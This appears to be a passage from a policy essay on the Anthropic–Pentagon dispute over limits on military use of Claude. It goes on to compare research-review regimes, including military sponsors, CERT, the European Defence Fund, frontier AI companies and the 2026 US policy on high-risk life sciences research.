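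The ultimatum is the best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view. Hegseth offered to drop his threats if Anthropic accepted his terms, and he did not ask Amodei to stop talking. But the breadth of the penalty supports Lin's view. If Anthropic's terms were the only problem, it's hard to see why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor could not buy it for civilian work. Lin considered those wider bans, while the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

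The majority's definition of "manipulation" could also cause trouble well beyond AI. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, says the ruling creates uncertainty for any commercial company that sells to the military. Software licenses usually restrict what a customer may do. If officials can treat any restriction they find unreasonable as "manipulation", a supplier risks a national security label by insisting on its standard terms. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

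The majority has a practical point, since a commander whose software fails during an attack has the same problem whether the supplier was malicious or principled. But Congress had already given the Pentagon ordinary ways to drop an unsuitable supplier without implying that the supplier was a saboteur.

### Where the case stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

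The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling blocks the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The government told the appeals court in September that the two designations were separate actions, so a loss on one did not affect the other, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic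 blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision as well.

Officials have not all acted as if they believed the label. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited in the California case. In September, a top Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Curi (2026) wrote in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was not entirely aligned on the company.

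### The terms other companies accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that "have never raised" Anthropic's concerns. His January order made "any lawful use" the standard for all of them. Under that standard, a supplier promises not to add its own restrictions, so only the law in force at the time limits what the military can do. Congress can narrow those limits by tightening the law, but the government may also be able to loosen them by reinterpreting it, without any change to the contract.

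Anthropic's wording, by contrast, would have kept the ban on mass surveillance of Americans in place even if a particular program were legal. This made it more protective, but neither "mass surveillance" nor "lethal autonomous warfare" has a settled meaning. The Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's agreement, or a lawsuit, to be sure that a borderline program was allowed.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The two reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that leaked a few days later. He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his verdict is weak evidence by itself. In principle, a technical safeguard could stop a forbidden use as it happens, which Anthropic's contract could not. Whether OpenAI's does so depends on what it blocks and who can switch it off.

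In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities. Their decision to support a competitor's policy in court suggests that they had less influence over their own companies than the Maven protesters had at Google, where employees changed the company's policy in 2018.

### Who should set the limits

The best case for the supplier is that it knows how its product fails. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave". If an engine maker says its engine is unsafe above a certain altitude, an air force should listen. A supplier can also refuse to sell, like anyone else. Anthropic's refusal led to public debate about a question of military AI that might otherwise have stayed in a private negotiation.

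An engine maker can warn the air force against flying above a certain altitude, but few people would want the company to have the power to stop the air force from doing so in an emergency. Nobody elected Anthropic, and the company could not see whether the Pentagon was respecting its limits. One supplier's refusal also achieves little if another company takes the contract the same day.

The military bases its claim on the fact that commanders answer to an elected president and must obey the law of armed conflict. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". An operation may depend on software from dozens of suppliers, and an officer cannot check each one's terms before acting. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticize the government and decline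 its business, but that the military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

The Pentagon also has its own rules, including a directive on autonomous weapons that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the department that must follow these rules also writes and interprets them, and can change them. In his January memo, Hegseth discussed responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which gives little reason to think he meant to make the rules stricter.

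Congress could set limits that apply to every supplier and outlast any one secretary. It could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to search commercial location records in bulk, or require a person to approve each strike against people. The European Union already has a rule excluding certain autonomous weapons, though it covers only what the EU's own fund pays for. The main argument against relying on Congress is its record. The strict version of the Mansfield Amendment lasted one year. The 2010 supply-chain law requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth's letters left that out and Congress did not ask for more.

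The answer may well differ for the two uses that Anthropic wanted to ban. Surveillance of Americans would raise questions about citizens' rights even if Claude worked perfectly, so Congress should decide whether to allow it. Much of the disagreement over autonomous weapons is about reliability, which people can test. The supplier should have to disclose what it knows about failures, and the Pentagon should have to show that a system is fit for a particular job before using it. Objections based on reliability weaken as models improve, so a permanent ban would need a different justification, such as the view that a person should always decide whether to kill.

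Until Congress acts, "all lawful uses" will include forms of surveillance that are legal mainly because nobody thought to prohibit them. A supplier's contract can prevent some of this surveillance, but only if the supplier or an independent party can check how the customer uses the model.

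## What the cases share and where they differ

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought largely over who had the right to refuse. Refusing can mean declining to fund, continue or release the work. The table covers the eight research cases on the question of who can refuse and on four others, with frontier AI companies in the last row for comparison. It omits DARPA's ethics advisers and its ASIMOV benchmarks because they inform other people's decisions.

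| Case | Who decides | At what stage | By what test | Who can refuse | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA review of cryptography papers | The author, after NSA advice | On submission to a journal | Harm to national security | The author; the NSA had no veto | The procedure and a count of papers |
| MIT campus and Lincoln Laboratory | Researchers on campus; the sponsor at Lincoln | Before the award on campus; before each release at Lincoln | Whether the terms restrict openness; the sponsor's release rules | The provost; the sponsor | Campus papers and cleared Lincoln papers |
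| CERT | CERT's staff | 45 days after the first report, by default | Active attacks, or an unusually hard fix | CERT; a vendor can only ask for more time | Each flaw, without an exploit |
| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | Before the final | Consent to open-source release | A team, by giving up the prize | Scores and code |
| Army robot alliances | Army Research Laboratory | Selection and renewal | Merit, Army relevance, collaboration, staff | The laboratory; a Pentagon official for studies on people | Calls, papers, SARA's short reports |
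| European Defence Fund | European Commission, with outside experts | Before the funding agreement | Law, ethics, human control of weapons | The Commission | The number of screenings, few outcomes |
| Australian method | The project team | Design | Checklist and risk matrix | Nobody, under the method itself | The method and worked cases |
| AI Forge | Governing Council | Abstract and pitch | Fit with a published challenge | The council | Challenges and entry rules |
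| Frontier AI company | Its executives | Before release | Dangerous capabilities | Executives, sometimes a board committee | Safety framework and system cards |

Most of these sponsors make their main decision before there is anything to publish. That protects researchers if a sponsor later changes its mind, but it may leave nobody able to act if the results are more dangerous than the proposal suggested. The NSA, Lincoln's sponsors and CERT instead review finished work, as frontier companies review finished models.

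"Safety review" can mean different things in different programs, because reviewers who consider harm differ in whom or what they want to protect. The NSA worried about American codes and intelligence, while CERT worried about people who run vulnerable software. The European experts consider, among other things, the people a weapon might strike. The published criteria for the Army's alliances and AI Forge do not cover misuse.

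A reviewer's formal power is a poor predictor of what it achieves. The NSA reached agreements without a veto, while the Commission is not publicly known to have used the veto it has.

Sponsors also publish their rules much more readily than their decisions. Anyone can look up which documents a foreign member of an AI Forge team needs, but not how most of the European fund's six full ethics assessments ended. Frontier companies are somewhat more open, since they publish test results in their system cards, though they choose what to include.

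### One method under five sets of rules

Suppose a team develops a new method for finding exploitable software flaws with an AI system. In tests, the method finds a dozen unknown flaws in a web server program that thousands of companies use. The team now has both the flaws and the method to disclose. CERT's procedure fits the flaws well, if the team is free to use it, but there is no patch for the method.

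A professor with a 6.1 university grant can submit the paper to a conference without asking anyone, unless the agency classifies the work first. If the university applied for a patent, defense agencies might see the application and ask for a secrecy order, as they did with George Davida's encryption device. Under the rules on fundamental research, the professor decides whether to release the code with the paper and whether to warn the server's developers first. Coordinated disclosure is now a strong custom, but these rules do not require it.

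Engineers at a company with a 6.3 contract would normally need written approval to release information about the contract, and the contracting officer can refuse for any reason. Read literally, the disclosure clause covers a private email to the server's developers as well as a conference paper, so the company might need permission before warning anyone about the dozen flaws. The clause gives the officer no guidance on weighing the safety of the server's users against the military value of flaws that nobody else knows about.

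In an Army alliance, the team might have developed the method while looking for weaknesses in robot software. Under TBAM, which uses 6.1 money, every member could normally publish it. Under SARA, which uses 6.2 money, a company would have to check whether its award allowed publication. SARA's terms also let the Army use the software for federal purposes and share it with others, so the team would not control who received its code even if it withheld the code from the public.

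Expert reviewers would question a European consortium before it had built anything, and could attach conditions to the grant, such as limits on who may receive the tool. The exclusion of autonomous weapons would not apply, because the tool finds flaws and does not attack people. If the method emerged unexpectedly in the second year, further review and the right to publish would depend on the conditions in the funding agreement. Those conditions are not public, so it is unclear whether reviewers have ever raised the criminal misuse of such a tool.

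A frontier AI company might apply its safety framework if the method made its own model much better at attacking software, since some frameworks, such as OpenAI's, cover cybersecurity. The company could then give the model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But if the method is a procedure that works with anyone's model, a threshold for the company's own models may not apply. The decision would then fall to ordinary publication review, where a manager may care as much about competitors as about attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government about their cryptographic discoveries, but a company would be largely free to decide whether to do the same here.

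### Whether funding shapes norms or selects people

Rules like these affect what researchers do. An engineer at Lincoln needs the sponsor's approval to publish, whatever she thinks about open science. It is harder to show that military money changes what researchers consider acceptable, because people who object to the work may never apply.

The largest body of data comes from *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations* (Probasco and Toney, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco and Toney searched a database of academic literature for papers from 2000 to 2021 with at least one author from a Pentagon organization or one of its contractor laboratories. They found 136,008 and sorted the institutions behind 100,158 of them by hand. About 31% of the sorted papers had a co-author from outside the Pentagon's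 network, and 83% of those had a university co-author.

Five of the ten universities that most often supplied co-authors host a Pentagon-affiliated research center. A center might draw professors into military projects they would otherwise never have considered. But the Pentagon might equally have placed its centers where it already had willing partners, and a count of papers is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

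Probasco and Toney say more about incentives. Researchers at contractor laboratories may get as much credit for a report to the sponsor, or a talk at a closed conference, as for an open paper. Their contracts often pay for hours of work, and a sponsor may not want to pay for months of revisions to a journal article. An engineer could gradually stop publishing for these reasons without changing her mind about openness.

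The study leaves out papers by university researchers with Pentagon funding but no Pentagon co-author, probably the most interesting group for this question. It also covers every science, and military medical institutions are among the most frequent publishers. It includes only published papers, so it cannot show what reviewers held back.

Surveys come closer to measuring attitudes. In a 2019 CSET survey of AI professionals at US companies, 39% were neutral about working on Pentagon projects, 38% were positive and 24% were negative. CSET had contacted several thousand people, but Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) put the number of respondents at 160. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, or those who disliked the subject may have ignored the invitation. A general question about the Pentagon also covers very different work, from disaster relief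 to targeting.

Gupta (2020), summarizing the survey for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reported that willingness varied with the type of work and with earlier exposure to Pentagon funding and projects. The link with exposure could arise because contact with the Pentagon made people more comfortable with it, or because people who were already comfortable sought out the contact.

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the government, surveyed software engineers and other technical staff in 2021. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022) reports that the survey found more similarities than differences in views on military AI among Silicon Valley employees, defense contractor employees and university alumni. If military money strongly changed people's views, or strongly attracted people who already agreed with it, the defense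 employees' views would probably stand out more. The result is therefore weak evidence against strong versions of both explanations, although CSET cautions that its own survey and RAND's differed in whom they sampled and how.

Other surveys of AI researchers don't show whether those with military grants differ from those without, because they compare other groups. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), for example, covered 524 researchers and found that they trusted bodies such as the United Nations to shape AI more than the American public did.

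A better study would survey researchers before and after their first military grant, along with applicants who narrowly missed one. Recruiting enough participants should be possible, since O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*.

Studies of research agendas look at what the funder wants. Widder and colleagues argue that Pentagon calls for proposals let the agencies and academics enlist each other. When a program reports progress but admits that problems remain, those problems become a reason for more funding. They also argue that the label "basic research" shelters scientists from moral questions by hiding the link between their work and its military uses. This account of how a call might affect researchers' thinking is plausible, but the evidence is the text of the calls. A professor can copy a call's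 language into an application without believing it, to fund work she already planned to do.

In *The Pentagon's Quest for Academic Intelligence*, an opinion piece in The Nation, Klare (2023) describes Army staff working with academics at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Texas at Austin. He says he could find no serious debate about such work at any of the universities involved, and takes this as a sign that concern has largely disappeared since the Vietnam era. But objectors may simply have chosen other projects. Klare also reports that the Army sends serving officers to Carnegie Mellon for two-year master's degrees. This suggests a more direct influence, since civilian students who share a laboratory with the officers may come to see military work as ordinary before they have thought much about it.

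The evidence so far is clearer that funding affects topics and publishing habits than that it affects beliefs. CERT's coordinated disclosure is the best example of a norm that spread through something other than selection, since many who adopted it had no tie to the Pentagon.

### The US policy on dual-use biology

American biologists have worked for more than a decade under rules that tie federal money to an experiment's possible harm. "Dual-use" in these rules means useful for both protection and harm. Debate over such research grew after scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and again in 2012, when two teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The government issued policies in 2012, 2014 and 2017, and combined them in the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024).

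The 2024 policy divided risky research into two categories. Category 1 involved a listed pathogen or toxin, a listed type of experimental result and a judgment about possible misuse (University of Utah, 2025). The lists contained more than 80 agents and nine kinds of result, according to the University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*. Category 2 covered more dangerous work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. *DURC Agents and Experiments*, from the Medical University of South Carolina, gives examples such as making a pathogen spread more easily between people or recreating an extinct one. An experiment that fell into both categories counted as Category 2.

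In July 2026 the government replaced this system with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy drops the list of agents and defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" by two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. It must also be able to cause serious harm to society. Federal agencies may not fund such research. They may fund "potential" cases, where experts would expect more than a trivial chance of one of the outcomes, but only after outside review.

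Suppose a virologist wants to study which mutations help a bird flu strain infect pigs. A change in the range of hosts is one of the seven outcomes, so she would go through these steps:

1. She states in writing whether the project meets either definition.
2. She and a university panel of at least five experts write a first analysis of risks and benefits before she applies.
3. If an agency wants to fund the project, they write a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiments to avoid the prohibited result.
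4. A single independent body for the whole government reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.
5. If the work later appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, she stops immediately and notifies the agency within 24 hours.

A researcher might say at the first step that a project raises no concern because that answer is convenient, so the review body may audit up to a quarter of these statements. A researcher or institution that commits a violation can lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility. A federally funded research and development center will run the review body to keep it independent, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

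### The record, and the break after May 2025

In 2017 the health department began a special review of the most dangerous proposals, and by 2024 it had reviewed four. Peer reviewers had already judged all four scientifically worthwhile. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two, on how bird flu spreads, with changes. It funded a third only without its risky part and did not fund the fourth. None of the military sponsors in the table has published a comparable record of refusing work because of its hazards.

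*High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives some sense of the wider workload. NIH officials told the auditors that the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by the older dual-use policies. These fell under different rules from the four special reviews, so the figures can't be used to calculate a refusal rate. GAO also found that the health department shared more about its risk reviews with other federal officials than with the public.

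The harm the reviews prevented is also difficult to estimate. None of the literature GAO examined identified an outbreak that had definitively come from this kind of research, though some of it raised the possibility that COVID-19 had. The experts GAO interviewed were evenly split on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses.

On May 5, 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In June, NIH announced that it would suspend work that met the order's definition and end support for some of that work abroad. The Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organization, reported more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis,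 and said that an NIH official had flagged another 172. The White House missed the 120-day deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The replacement policy arrived more than ten months late. Agencies and universities have until mid-January 2027 to implement most of it, and the suspension continues at each agency until that agency has issued guidance and the new review body exists. Scientists who read the policy disagreed about its likely effects. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favors stricter controls, said it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society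 for Microbiology warned that the broad definitions could stop work the country needs in an outbreak (ASM, 2026).

### Objections to copying the test for AI

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) proposed applying to language models the seven biological categories that a federal advisory board drew up in 2007, and looked for an equivalent of each. They matched making a pathogen more harmful with using a model for disinformation, deepfakes or stronger cyberattacks, and disrupting immunity with outpacing defenses such as watermarks and fact-checking tools.

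The translation is clever but too broad. Almost any capable language model can write persuasive text or help with code, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that powerful generative AI research in general should count as dual-use research of concern. If nearly every project qualified for review, reviewers would have little basis for deciding where to spend their time. An AI version would need narrower outcomes, such as finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software without human help.

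Even that outcome would be a problem to prohibit, because defenders need the same ability. A ban on research that "seeks" it would have made the AI Cyber Challenge ineligible for federal money. Vaccine developers can often work without making a virus more dangerous, but someone has to find a software flaw before anyone can repair it. The suspended tuberculosis grants show how a broad definition can halt defensive work. For AI, attaching conditions on access and release would probably be better than refusing funding.

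The biology policy mostly does not cover AI. Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, is exempt unless it involves a listed foreign entity. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov reported in *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) that a White House group will monitor the overlap between biology and AI. The exemption is defensible in biology because someone still has to make the agent, which gives others a chance to intervene. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one such chance, and in June 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed a letter asking Congress to require it. A program that finds software flaws can be used as soon as its code runs, so there is no later stage at which to intervene.

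Another possibility is to restrict data instead of projects. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control, with no restrictions on the great majority of biological data and the strictest on data about changes that make pandemic viruses more dangerous. The paper cites some experimental support from two biological models whose developers left certain viral data out of training. The models did worse on related tasks, and further training on such data restored some of the ability. This approach could cover private developers if Congress made it law. It would not help much with the flaw-finding method, because that method's training material is ordinary source code, much of it already public.

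The most serious objection is that a condition on federal grants does not bind a company that takes none. The U.S. government concedes in the 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. For now, the policy extends a little beyond the grants. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must also report risky work paid for by others. An institution that receives none is "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight and may lose future eligibility if it does not. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* describes the same gap in a rule on DNA orders and argues that Congress should close it.

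The gap would be much wider in AI, because frontier companies fund most of their own research. A grant-based test would require months of review for the professor with the flaw-finding method, while a company with a far more capable model could develop the same method without any review. The government could add a hazard test to its contracts with the companies, but the Pentagon has just used its position as a customer to demand fewer restrictions from Anthropic, and a company that disliked the test could give up the contract and continue its research.
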